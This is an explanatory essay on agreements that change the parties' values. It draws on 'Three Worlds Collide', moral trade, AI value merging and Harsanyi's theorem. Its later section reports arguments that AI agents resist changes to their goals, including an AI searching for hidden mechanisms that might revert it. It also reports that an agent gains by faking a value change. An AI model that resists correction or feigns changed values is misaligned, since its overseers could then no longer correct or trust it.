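# Agreements that change what the parties value: whether the change is bad and whether its manner matters

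## The alien bargain that raised the question

A value-changing agreement is a negotiated settlement that changes the values of at least one party. A value here is something a person or group cares about for its own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, so it is not one of their values, but their children's happiness usually is. Values change when a party gains one, loses one, or gives an existing one a different weight or meaning. Ordinary bargaining produces a trade, which changes what the parties do but not what they value, as when a buyer and seller agree on the price of a car.

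Marriage is an everyday example of such an agreement. Suppose an observant Jewish woman and a Catholic man want to live together and raise children. They could trade, spending Passover with her family and Christmas with his, each sitting politely through the other's holiday. Many couples want more than that. She would like him to care about the Sabbath itself, not just put up with it for her sake. He would like her to stop minding when the children go to church. Neither can change what they care about on command, so they can only promise to live in a way that may bring the change about.

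Suppose the agreement works. If he now loves the Sabbath, he has gained a value. If she still cares about strict observance but now cares more about peace with his parents, she has reweighted two values she already had. And if both always wanted a religious upbringing for the children, and now think an upbringing in either tradition counts, they have reinterpreted a value they still hold.

In 1967 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher classified value changes more finely. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel 2025) uses his classification to explain how technology alters what societies care about. On Rescher's account, people acquire and abandon values. They also rescale them, or reweight them, when they give one more or less importance relative to the others. They can reinterpret a value in two ways. They redeploy it when they extend it to things it did not cover before,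 and they restandardize it when they change the scale on which they judge how far they have achieved it. The couple redeploy "religious upbringing" when they extend it to a second religion, and they would restandardize it if they decided that four services a year were enough. Rescher's remaining category, redistribution, is the spread or decline of a value within a society. Nickel adds that values tend to change in bundles rather than one at a time, although people get by with a good deal of incoherence among them. A couple who agree to change one value may therefore find that others have changed too.

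### Three species and an offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, imagined an agreement between whole species that would change what they value in *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction novella he published in eight parts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He said he wrote it to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics (what moral words mean if morality needs nothing supernatural) and rational conduct. It also works as a thought experiment about such agreements, because every party acts decently by its own standards and has to consider altering itself.

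A human ship travels to the site of an exploded star and meets two other ships there. One belongs to a crystalline species whom the humans name the Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may spawn a hundred children, and the adults eat nearly all of them. The practice began as a way to keep a tribe's numbers within its food supply, and the rest of Babyeater morality grew around it, so their word for "good" literally means eating children. The children can think and talk. They run away and plead, and they take about a month to die inside the adult. One reader calculated from the story's figures that nearly half of all living Babyeaters must be dying this way at any moment. The species has the technology to limit its births but chooses not to use it.

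The other ship belongs to the Superhappies, whose technology is far ahead of everyone else's. They pass thoughts and genes through the same medium, so sex is also how they speak. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. Because they feel what others feel, continued human suffering makes them suffer too, and they ask the humans to end it. Akon, who commands the human ship, objects that humans chose to keep pain. The Superhappy negotiator answers that human children never chose it, and that a hurt child does not reflect on the meaning of pain and only wants it to stop.

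That reply is awkward for the crew, who had been saying much the same about the Babyeaters' children. Their best plan was to alter those children so that they would grow up not wanting to eat their offspring, and to sterilize or imprison the adults. They had not thought of giving the Babyeaters anything in exchange.

The Superhappies do think of that. They propose to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species", a utility function being a rule that gives each outcome a number showing how much an agent prefers it. They would go on adjusting until each species found the result good enough, and they would pay compensation for every change they demanded. The terms of the Superhappy offer are these:

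| Species | Gives up | Takes on | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are aware; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Young who flee, scream and voice simple objections, but become self-aware only after the hunt | Two other species that share their central practice |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they become sentient | Superhappies with a sense of humor, an interest in more complex pleasures and art that humans enjoy; a shared-thought form of love |
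| Superhappies | Their present, simpler pleasures, provided that total pleasure does not fall much | The same infant-eating; humor, though without lying; new tastes in art | An end to the suffering they feel through others; sex with humans by mechanical aids |

Nearly every kind of value change appears somewhere in the table. Humans and Superhappies would acquire a value that neither had. The Babyeaters would keep their value but reinterpret it, since a hunt for creatures with no awareness would now count as fulfilling it. The Superhappies would restandardize pleasure. Pain is harder to classify because few people value it for its own sake. Humans stand to lose whatever they care about that depends on being able to suffer. Akon gives the example of sympathy, saying that someone who did not hurt when others hurt would be less the sort of person they wanted to be.

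The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse, and say they will then impose the changes by force. They say only that they hope the humans will be more reasonable. When one officer refuses, the ship's expert on alien psychology points out that nobody had offered them that option. Akon still finds the proposal fair. He thinks the Superhappies would have suggested the same terms if they had been the weaker side, and he notices that they are offering humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters.

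He also warns them that he cannot speak for all humankind. The negotiator dismisses this because she thinks one ordinary decision-maker's choice is good evidence of what the others would choose. Nickel calls the process she has in mind simple value change, in which nearly everybody in a society swaps one scheme of values for another. He argues that it fits only part of the historical record, because different groups often move in different directions under the same pressure. His example is the sexual revolution in the United States, which looked uniform in the dominant account but was not.

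### The two endings

Akon says he is inclined to accept. After talks with the Babyeater ship's crew fail, the Superhappies destroy the ship and leave to transform the Babyeaters first, which they expect to take several weeks. Yudkowsky wrote two endings from this point.

In the "Normal Ending" the humans go home and wait. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when the terms become known. On Earth many more people do the same, and many parents also kill their children. The Superhappies keep their side of the bargain promptly. Their ships, which had looked repulsive to humans, arrive as shifting crystal that a human or a Babyeater would find beautiful. Akon believes the survivors will regret the children's deaths far more once they move closer to the Superhappy point of view, and will also regret not having eaten the bodies. He is frightened, but he steps into the capsule that has come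 for him. As it rises toward the alien ship, he pinches himself hard to feel pain one last time. In the closing line, he lives happily ever after.

The "True Ending" depends on invented physics. Ships travel between stars along fixed links, and a ship's engine can make a star explode, which destroys every link that leads to it. The crew had already considered blowing up the star where the three species met, but rejected the idea because it would also have cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters, and the children would have gone on dying. In this version, an officer called the Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, knocks Akon unconscious. The Confessor explains that Akon was sane, but was also honest and would have kept his word. The ship returns to Huygens, the inhabited system on the route to Earth, and destroys its star. About fifteen billion people live there, and they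 get less than four hours' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. The rest of humanity escapes unchanged, and the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters.

### How readers divided

According to *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the storytelling wiki All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions to the novella is to prefer the ending in which humanity gives in. The page treats this as a failure on the author's part. Yudkowsky called the other ending "True", but that label alone is weak evidence that he preferred it. He took the labels for both endings from visual novels, a kind of interactive fiction, and announced that the second would count as the true one only if a reader thought of it before he posted the first. His comments are clearer evidence of his view. He described the Superhappies as about as nice as aliens could be while remaining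 irrevocably opposed to human values, and he seemed a little alarmed at how many readers were coming round to their arguments.

Yudkowsky's list of posts shows 499 comments on the last four parts, dated 3 to 6 February 2009. Readers were not polled, but the comments show wide disagreement about the offer. Some readers could not see what was so terrible about it, since the infants would never have been conscious, nobody would feel disgust any longer, and love and technology would both improve. One accepted it on condition that removing pain did not wreck the rest of the human mind, which is a sensible worry if changing one value also changes others. Another attributed much of the resistance to status quo bias and remarked that a person of twenty-five differs a great deal from the same person at five. That is true, but growing up takes twenty years and is not negotiated under threat from an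 alien fleet.

On the other side, one reader called the plan an order rather than a compromise, because the Superhappies could enforce whatever they liked. Another thought the exchange absurd, since alien jokes and art are worth next to nothing to people who must give up their identity to get them. Several asked how the Superhappies could call terms fair when the Babyeaters had rejected them. Some readers drafted counteroffers.

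The comments don't show how most people would judge such an agreement. The commenters followed a blog about reasoning and chose whether to write, and the story stipulates many things that would be in doubt in life, such as whether the alteration works as described. Readers' choice between the endings is also a poor measure of what they think of the change itself. One reader said that he would turn the offer down if it came as a gift, but that he could not prefer the deaths of fifteen billion people to it, so he counts among those who favor acceptance even though he thinks the change is bad.

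A reader commenting on *Three Worlds Collide* suggested that people may reflexively defend their strong moral beliefs when they face a hard choice, just when they ought to be examining them. If so, horror at the offer is weak evidence that the offer is horrible. The same applies to readers who accept the offer, since the belief that pain is simply bad is also a strong moral belief.

A story is better at testing whether a principle holds when the roles are reversed. Anyone who would rewrite the Babyeaters for the sake of their children needs a reason why the Superhappies may not rewrite humanity for the sake of its children, and "ours suffer less" is a difference of degree. A story can also show that two objections that usually occur together are separate, by describing a case in which a person feels only one of them.

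### Three objections in one comment

A commenter on the seventh part, which contains the True Ending, was not at all confident that compromise with the Superhappies would be very bad, even leaving aside the probably larger benefit of making the Superhappies more like us. The commenter objected more to the "abruptness and exogenousness" of the change than to its result. Humanity would receive its new values from outsiders within weeks instead of developing them itself. The commenter also repeated a warning from other readers that a policy of compromise would lead to the "dilution of everyone's values into oblivion", and might be highly undesirable for that reason.

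People may object to the agreement on different grounds, and each would call for a different remedy. Someone may object to the end state, meaning the values the parties hold after carrying out the agreement and the world they then live in. If eating infants is wrong even when the infants feel nothing, it stays wrong however gently people come to want it, and only different terms would help. Someone else may object to the manner of change: how fast it happens, who starts it, whether the parties consent, and whether they come to the new values for reasons they can follow. A person with only this objection could welcome the same end state if humanity had reached it over five centuries of argument. Similarly, the Catholic husband may be glad at fifty that he loves the Sabbath, but still be appalled at the idea of a pill that would have made him love it overnight at twenty-five.

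Dilution is the fall in the weight of a party's original values as it makes one agreement after another. Someone can worry about it even if they find nothing wrong with the end state or the manner of any single agreement. The story gives this worry some force. Humanity has met two species and found both intolerable by human standards, and at least one of them finds humanity intolerable in turn. Akon concludes that almost every other species they meet will be the same, so each meeting would be an occasion for another bargain. The Superhappies face this as much as anyone, since they change themselves at every settlement. A reader of an earlier part had asked what would become of them if they kept meeting species that all pulled their values in the same direction.

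## Does the agreement change values or only conduct?

Most agreements leave everyone's values alone, so they raise no worries about how values change or erode. Anyone judging a proposed deal therefore has to find out whether it requires the parties to want different things or only to do different things. The wording may not make this clear. A husband who promises to "respect the Sabbath" may mean that he will turn off his phone on Saturdays, or that he will try to become someone who loves the day.

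### Compromise without conversion

Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, counts an agreement as a compromise only if both sides voluntarily make concessions and some of their disagreement survives. In his example, if the buyer and seller of an old apartment discuss its condition and come to agree on the correct price, they no longer disagree and have no need to compromise. If they settle on a price that the seller still thinks is a little low and the buyer still thinks is a little high, they have compromised. An outsider who sees only the sale may be unable to tell which happened.

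A value-changing agreement fits neither description. Once the parties have carried it out, they may no longer disagree, like the pair who found the correct price, but they will have got there by bargaining rather than by persuading each other.

Philosophers usually separate conflicts of principle from conflicts of interest, but Räikkä's examples suggest that both can put people's values at stake. In one, two doctors favor different medicines for a patient who cannot take both at once, so they agree to try one for three days and then the other for at least six. Räikkä groups this with conflicts of principle because it depends on a judgment about what is right. In another, Cecilia and Deborah would like to see more of each other but could meet only on Sunday morning, when Cecilia feels bound to be in church and Deborah wants to be with her ill mother. This is a conflict of interest in his sense,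 although church may matter to Cecilia as much as anything does. The two kinds differ in what each person has to think of the other. A doctor who believes in her medicine must think that her colleague ought to agree, or one would wonder whether she really believes in it, whereas Cecilia need not think that Deborah ought to go to church.

Both pairs can settle without anyone changing their mind. Cecilia and Deborah can take turns going along with each other. The doctors can compromise over what to do while their judgments still differ. Räikkä quotes a remark by Peter Jones and Ian O'Flynn that such people do not, strictly speaking, compromise their judgments.

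Many philosophers have thought conflicts of principle especially hard to settle by compromise. Theodore Benditt argued that people who believe they are in the right will not see their opponents' claims as legitimate, and that people who give way on a principle risk losing the esteem of others and even their self-esteem. Søren Holm pointed to the unease that follows such a compromise. For example, an opponent of euthanasia who accepts a law allowing it has to live with killings she considers profoundly wrong.

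Räikkä replies that people compromise because they expect to be better off on balance, and seldom because they find the other side's claim legitimate. A person can also advance moral goals by conceding a moral point. Unease and pride can arise in compromises that don't involve principles, too. Someone who loves her old house may refuse to sell it for less than her price, and a businesswoman who wants a reputation for toughness loses some of it whenever she meets the other side halfway.

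Räikkä's replies show that principles need not be harder to compromise on than ordinary interests. He leaves the question of whether people find them harder in practice to empirical research, of which he doubts there is much. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, mentions a finding that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. If that is right, principles do differ from ordinary interests, at least in what people will accept in return for a concession. Still, nobody in this debate supposes that the parties must come to share a principle before they can compromise, so a deep disagreement does not prove that someone has to change what they value.

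### Trading across a moral disagreement

A deal can be worthwhile because the parties' values differ. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) uses that term for any trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because meat production causes suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul does not think animals matter morally, while Victoria cares about poverty but gives only about $100 a year. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. By giving up a small convenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to a cause he believes in, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals. If Paul came to care about animals as much as she does, he would give up meat anyway and she would gain nothing from the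 trade.

The method works even when people want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The gifts would roughly cancel out. They both think well of the charity Oxfam, so they give it the whole $2,000 instead. Neither changes their view on gun control.

Ord describes a similar but larger case, in which websites let Americans swap votes in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state would vote for Ralph Nader, and a supporter of Nader in a swing state would vote for Gore. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader still got one toward the 5 percent share he needed for federal funding. Thousands of people on these sites offered to vote for someone else's favorite, which is a considerable change of conduct, but they did not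 have to like that candidate any better.

Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, applies the same reasoning to whole ideologies competing for control of the future. He imagines deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists who would eliminate most of them because of the suffering they contain. Each side has an even chance of winning outright, so if each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this at about 60. He made up the numbers, but the reasoning holds whenever each side can give up something that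 matters little to it but a lot to the other.

As an exception, Tomasik notes that some agents might get more out of each additional unit of resources than out of the one before. If an agent's utility is the square of the resources it controls, an even chance of getting everything, M, is worth M²/2 on average, while half of everything for certain is worth only M²/4, so the agent would rather fight. He thinks such agents are rare.

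None of this requires either side to care about the other's goals. Tomasik says explicitly that compromise can make sense for people who give those goals no weight, or who dread them. But a trade does require trust, and Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul keeps to his diet when she is not there, and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway, which Paul himself may not know for certain. Friends can more easily trust each other's word on both points, but a friend also tends to want what you want, and might have done you the favor without getting anything in return.

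### Merging instead of trading

*Trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post by Dai (2008), compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. The companies can trade, but then they must bargain and enforce their contracts, and they will miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these difficulties but leaves the owners relying on managers and employees with aims of their own. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid this problem with merging by building a new AI that pursued a weighted average of their two utility functions, then handing it everything they had. They would need to check its goals only once, while they were building it.

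The blogger Scott Alexander calls a merger of this kind a values handshake. In his example, quoted on the *Values handshakes* page of LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet and agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war. To avoid the war, each rewrites itself as an agreed successor that wants a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

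If U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions, the merged agent's utility function is

U = wU₁ + (1−w)U₂

where w is the first party's weight, a number between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5 the two sets of values count equally. At w = 1 the first party has won outright.

Suppose two regions each hold 100 units of metal. In the first region, a unit makes 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack. In the second, it makes 1 paperclip or 3 thumbtacks. If a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker split each region equally, the paperclip maker gets 50 units in each and makes 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 paperclips. The thumbtack maker likewise makes 200 thumbtacks.

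Now suppose they merge with equal weights, counting each paperclip or thumbtack as one unit of utility. In the first region, a unit of metal adds 1.5 to U as paperclips and 0.5 as thumbtacks, so the merged agent makes only paperclips there. It makes only thumbtacks in the second region and ends up with 300 of each.

The parties can do just as well by trading as by merging, which weakens this argument for merging. After the parties halve each region, the paperclip maker can swap its 50 units in the second region for the thumbtack maker's 50 units in the first. Each then has all of the region that suits it and makes 300. Tomasik describes a similar swap between a faction that needs planets for their iron and one that needs stars for their energy. Alexander counts the efficient use of resources as an advantage of merging over dividing up the universe, but he says that the merged AIs would get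 it "without having to trade", so he does not deny that trade could provide it too.

| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | What the parties want afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight for everything at even odds, with no damage | 200 on average | 200 on average | The same as before |
| Halve both regions | 200 | 200 | The same as before |
| Halve both regions, then swap | 300 | 300 | The same as before |
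| Merge with equal weights | 300 | 300 | Both products equally |
| Merge with 80 percent of the weight on paperclips | 400 | 0 | Both products, but paperclips four times as much |

A merger therefore needs another reason in its favor, and the obvious candidate is enforcement. After the swap, the paperclip maker would still gain by seizing the second region, where it could make another 100 paperclips. It places no value on the 300 thumbtacks that would be lost, so the thumbtack maker needs guards. After a merger with equal weights, the same seizure would change U by 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100, so neither party would want to attempt it. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on the same subject, concludes that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves.

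Changing values does less to reduce the need for monitoring when the parties cannot inspect each other's minds. Dai thought that minds unable to fuse could instead alter themselves to share one utility function, but that they might need a trusted third party to verify the change. He pointed out that the process might stop when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left to check on them. Verification is even harder for people. A husband who has come to love the Sabbath needs no one watching him on Saturdays, but his wife cannot look inside his mind to confirm that he loves it. Although she has less need to police his conduct, she has more reason to wonder whether he is sincere.

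### What a merged agent would have to be like

A merger does not necessarily divide output in proportion to the parties' weights. In the last row of the table, a party with a fifth of the weight gets nothing. Alexander's 60-40 weights would not produce a 60-40 split here either. With w = 0.6, a unit of metal in the second region adds 0.6 to U as paperclips and 1.2 as thumbtacks, so the agent still makes 300 of each. The output stays the same until w reaches 0.75, above which all the metal in both regions becomes paperclips.

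A trade can specify an outcome more precisely than a merger of values can. If the paperclip maker were in the stronger position, it might demand half of the second region as well as all of the first, leaving 350 paperclips and 150 thumbtacks. No value of w makes the merged agent prefer that outcome to every other. At exactly 0.75, it is indifferent between that outcome, 300 of each, and 400 paperclips with no thumbtacks. *Total utilitarianism is fine* notes that a rule that multiplies utilities could select such in-between outcomes, while a rule that adds them cannot.

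A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 explains why the parties might stick with adding their utilities anyway. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) presents it in terms of individuals and a moral observer who judges on their behalf, and the merged agent can stand in for the observer. Suppose that, under uncertainty, each party and the merged agent chooses whatever gives it the highest utility on average, and that the merged agent prefers one option to another whenever both parties do. Then the merged agent must maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

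A different rule also fails. Suppose an agent multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of thumbtacks and maximizes the average result. It has only two plans to choose from. It can toss a coin and turn all the metal into one product or the other, which gives each party 200 on average, or it can waste some of the metal and make 150 of each. Both parties prefer the coin toss. But the coin toss always scores zero, because one of the two numbers is zero, while the wasteful plan scores 150 × 150 = 22,500, so the agent chooses the wasteful plan against the wishes of both its makers.

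The theorem leaves w open. Its conditions allow even w = 1, and in practice the weights would depend on bargaining power. The weights are also meaningless until the parties agree on how to measure utility. If the paperclip maker counted each paperclip as two units instead of one, its own choices would be the same, but its wishes would count twice as much in the sum. Mongin reports that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the result as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being. Parties to a merger can set that dispute aside, because they want a workable joint agent and need not claim that its goals are right.

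Some of the theorem's assumptions are harder to set aside. Real people do not always choose what is best on average, and sometimes they cannot rank two things. The Jewish wife might be unable to say whether strict observance matters more to her than peace with her in-laws. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* extends the result to people who cannot rank some options, but the group's preferences then follow from a set of rules for combining utilities, and there may be no single weighted sum that represents them.

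Another difficulty comes up in the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post that applies the theorem to an AI acting for humanity. (CEV, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) One commenter imagined an agent that gets 1 unit of utility if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and nothing otherwise, and a rival that gets the same payoff for staples. Each would have a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. If the two merge into an agent that makes only paperclips, the staple agent gets nothing and would have done better to fight. A coin toss would give each a 50 percent chance, which is better than fighting.

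But the merged agent has no reason to toss a coin. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the relevant condition, independence: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better. So an agent that prefers paperclips to staples must also prefer paperclips for certain to a coin toss between the two. The commenters discussed having the original agents toss the coin first and then build whichever AI it selected. That works, but the AI they build will want only paperclips or only staples, so the agents will have agreed to a fair lottery over whose values survive without merging their values.

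The post also assumes that the people whose preferences the AI combines, and the preferences themselves, stay fixed. Its author gives the practical reason that people would otherwise have an incentive to create, destroy or modify other people to tilt the sum in their favor. The assumption matters even more for an agreement that changes values, because U₁ and U₂ are the values the parties hold before they merge. The theorem shows how to combine those values, but not whether the parties should give them up.

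### When conduct is not enough

Changing a party's values can be convenient because it makes an agreement easier to enforce. It becomes necessary when one party cares about what the other thinks or feels and no change in behavior will satisfy it. The paperclip maker does not care about the thumbtack maker's thoughts or feelings as long as the paperclips get made. The Superhappies, however, would be hurt by human pain no matter how well humans treated them.

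Caring about others' feelings does not always lead this far, because people often cause suffering without valuing it. Tomasik imagines future factions running computer programs that suffer as they learn. Those who want less suffering could pay the others to use slightly more expensive programs that do not suffer, and the others would lose nothing they cared about. He thinks the deep ecologists might be open to a similar offer. If some of them want only the spectacle of wildlife, lifelike robot animals might satisfy them, with each animal's capacity to suffer switched off when another robot eats it.

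Others would refuse a substitute for what they value. Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that he was glad to know there were predators in his woods even if he never saw them, and that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. Dennett values the animals themselves, so no imitation can replace them. Akon's defense of pain in Yudkowsky's story is similar, because a painless substitute for sympathy would not give him what he values.

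Humanity might still try to compromise with the Superhappies by giving up pain but keeping its values. People would then feel no pain but still believe that a life without it was a lesser one. The Superhappies might accept this if they cared only about feelings and if people could regret the loss without being distressed by it. People probably could not, because those who badly want something back usually mind being without it, and the Superhappies would feel that distress too.

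The wife who wants her husband to love the Sabbath cares about what he wants, and no amount of considerate behavior can substitute for that. Similarly, on some moral views, a donation to the poor may have little or no moral value if the donor makes it only to keep a bargain. Ord replies that it would be puzzling if people who hold such a view saw nothing better about a situation in which poor people got help. He adds that societies threaten would-be murderers with jail, and that anyone who sees value in preventing murder that way should see value in such trades too. This is a good answer for people who care about results as well as motives, as most do, but it does not address a concern about motives alone.

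A trade might improve motives later. Ord considers a vegetarian who avoids meat because it is the compassionate thing to do. If she makes a deal in which a friend stops eating meat, the friend does not become compassionate at once. But Ord draws on Aristotle's idea that people become just by doing just things, even if they begin for the wrong reasons, to suggest that the friend may become more compassionate in time. Tomasik notices a similar tendency for people to adopt a compromise for practical reasons and later see it as right in itself. If they are right, an agreement that covers only conduct may still change values, even if nobody agreed to that.

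People can also bargain for a chance to change someone's values. Tomasik's example is a farmer, Joe, who believes that Black Americans deserve to be slaves and does not want to have his mind changed. His opponents might offer him something he wants, such as a couple of shirts, in exchange for letting them try to persuade him. Joe would be agreeing only to listen, and he would keep his belief unless they persuaded him.

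Someone who badly wants another person to think differently may still care how the change happens. A doctor who believes in her medicine wants her colleague to agree because he sees why it is better. If she paid him to say so, or gave him a pill that made him believe it, he would stop arguing, but he still would not have seen why it is better.

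## By whose values should the outcome be judged?

A couple who agree to change what they care about can't judge the result as they would a renovated kitchen, by tastes that have stayed much the same. At twenty-five, the Catholic husband might think the bargain a bad one, since it takes up his Saturdays and gives him in return a love of the Sabbath that he does not want. At fifty, if the bargain has worked, he will think it a good one, though he may have the same facts both times.

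He could judge the outcome by the values he holds when he decides, the values he will hold afterwards, or a mixture of the two. He might also hope that there is a right answer about what to value, in which case his own opinion at either age would be irrelevant.

### Judging by the values you have now

Most of the argument for judging by present values comes from writing about artificial agents, because a machine that can edit its own goals has to decide whether to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any AI able to improve itself would try to protect its utility function. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript he posted in 2009, he describes an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talks the agent into wanting to burn them, it will not only abandon its original goal but work against it.

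Bostrom (2012) puts the argument more generally in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, or values, if it is still pursuing them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument does not cover goals that an agent holds only as a means to something else, because a sensible agent drops those whenever it finds a better means.

The usual illustration is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. If he is offered the pill and knows what it does, he will refuse, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he does not want people to be murdered. It makes no difference to him that the later Gandhi would be happy with the arrangement. He can see exactly what a single pill would do, but a series of small doses might be harder to refuse. The argument assumes only that Gandhi cares what happens after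 he takes the pill and can predict it. It doesn't assume that his values are correct or that changing one's values is wrong.

Since the argument is about consequences, it can also favor a change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, hold that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off by its current one. Suppose a hundred killers offer to take a pill that would cure them if Gandhi takes the pill that would make him a killer. If each of them would have murdered one person a year, and the altered Gandhi would do the same, the exchange prevents ninety-nine murders a year. If all Gandhi wants is fewer murders, he should accept.

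Most people would expect the real Gandhi to refuse anyway. He presumably cares about not being a murderer himself, as well as about how many murders there are, and no improvement in other people's conduct could make up for his becoming one. The paperclip maker has no such values about its own conduct, so it could merge with the thumbtack maker to get extra paperclips and not mind that the merged agent would love thumbtacks too. How far a party's present values allow it to bargain over those values therefore depends on whether it cares who does the thing it values, or only that the thing gets done.

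The commenter on Yudkowsky's story who expected a larger benefit from making the Superhappies more like us was reasoning as the paperclip maker would. Suppose that, by present human standards, the agreement makes each human life worse by 5 points, and that a sense of humor and better art make each Superhappy life better by 1. The gains and losses balance if there are five Superhappies for every human. If there are fifty, the agreement is a large net gain by those standards. Readers who thought alien humor was worth almost nothing would put the gain much lower, and anyone attached to human values as such would count a further loss. But they would be disputing the numbers, and present values alone would not oblige them to refuse every such offer.

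Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may need to change its values in order to serve them, because others may respond to the values themselves if they can observe them. Keeping the old values and behaving as the altered agent would may then not be enough. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot you, and then destroy everything you care about, unless your utility function changes.

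They also give a less violent case, in which an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI has nothing to gain by paying. Alice expects this, so she treats it badly. If the AI visibly changes itself so that it hates to break its word, Alice cooperates, and the AI does better by its old values even after paying her. Bostrom lists this as a reason for altering one's goals. He also lists one that fits the Superhappies better, which is that other agents may have preferences about what you value, and you may gain by satisfying them.

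An agent that reasons this way also has a motive to cheat, because its best outcome by its present values is to appear to change without actually changing. Miller and colleagues accept this and expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. The husband is tempted in the same way, because seeming to love the Sabbath while still not caring about it would be best by the values he holds at twenty-five.

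Whether to accept a deal and whether the change is good are different questions, even if both are judged by present values. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes AI systems that agree to new goals because refusing would be worse. A very poor system might accept a marketer's payment to start caring about the marketer's products. A defeated system might avoid destruction by accepting goals that keep part of what it wanted. A criminal system might take on law-abiding values to stay out of prison. By its present values, each does better than if it refused, but worse than if the others had left it alone.

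Suppose humans rate their present life at 100, life under the Superhappy terms at 60, and the same changes imposed without compensation at 50. If the Superhappies will use force against anyone who refuses, accepting is better than refusing by 10, but it is still a loss of 40 compared with their present life. A person could consistently accept the offer and still think it a disaster.

A more serious difficulty is that once the change has happened, the new values are the present ones, and the agent has just as much reason to protect them. In the story that opens their paper, Miller and colleagues describe an AI that once wanted only paperclips and has since come to care about people. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to change it back, and it uses considerable computing power to look for one. Similarly, if Gandhi had taken the pill, his argument against taking it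 would become an argument against taking the antidote. A Babyeater could use the same argument. The argument explains why agents defend their values, but it gives nobody else a reason to think those values are worth defending.

Bostrom notes, however, that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. Someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to be someone who cares about another in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the new value with them. In both cases the change serves something the person values now. Likewise, the husband may not love the Sabbath but may wish he did. If so, the agreement serves values he already has.

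### Judging by the values you will have later

People who press an unwelcome change on someone often say "you'll thank me later", and sometimes they are right. Yudkowsky's "Normal Ending", in which the Superhappies alter humanity, counts as a good outcome if outcomes are judged by whether the people living in them are glad of them.

Any successful alteration would pass the test of later approval. The Superhappies could have given humanity almost any values and, provided the procedure worked, humanity would have been grateful. If a change is equally likely to be good or bad, and people come to approve of 90 percent of good changes and 60 percent of bad ones, then learning that they approve raises the probability that the change was good from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. If the procedure guarantees approval in both cases, the probability stays at 50 percent. A husband who has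 spent his Saturdays with his wife's family for twenty-five years could have come to resent it, so his gladness at fifty is some evidence that the change in him was good, which it would not be if a pill had produced it.

The same problem affects nudges, which steer people toward a choice without forbidding the others. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person it steered approves of it. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes up an objection to this test by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, they may well approve of it afterwards, but only because their values changed.

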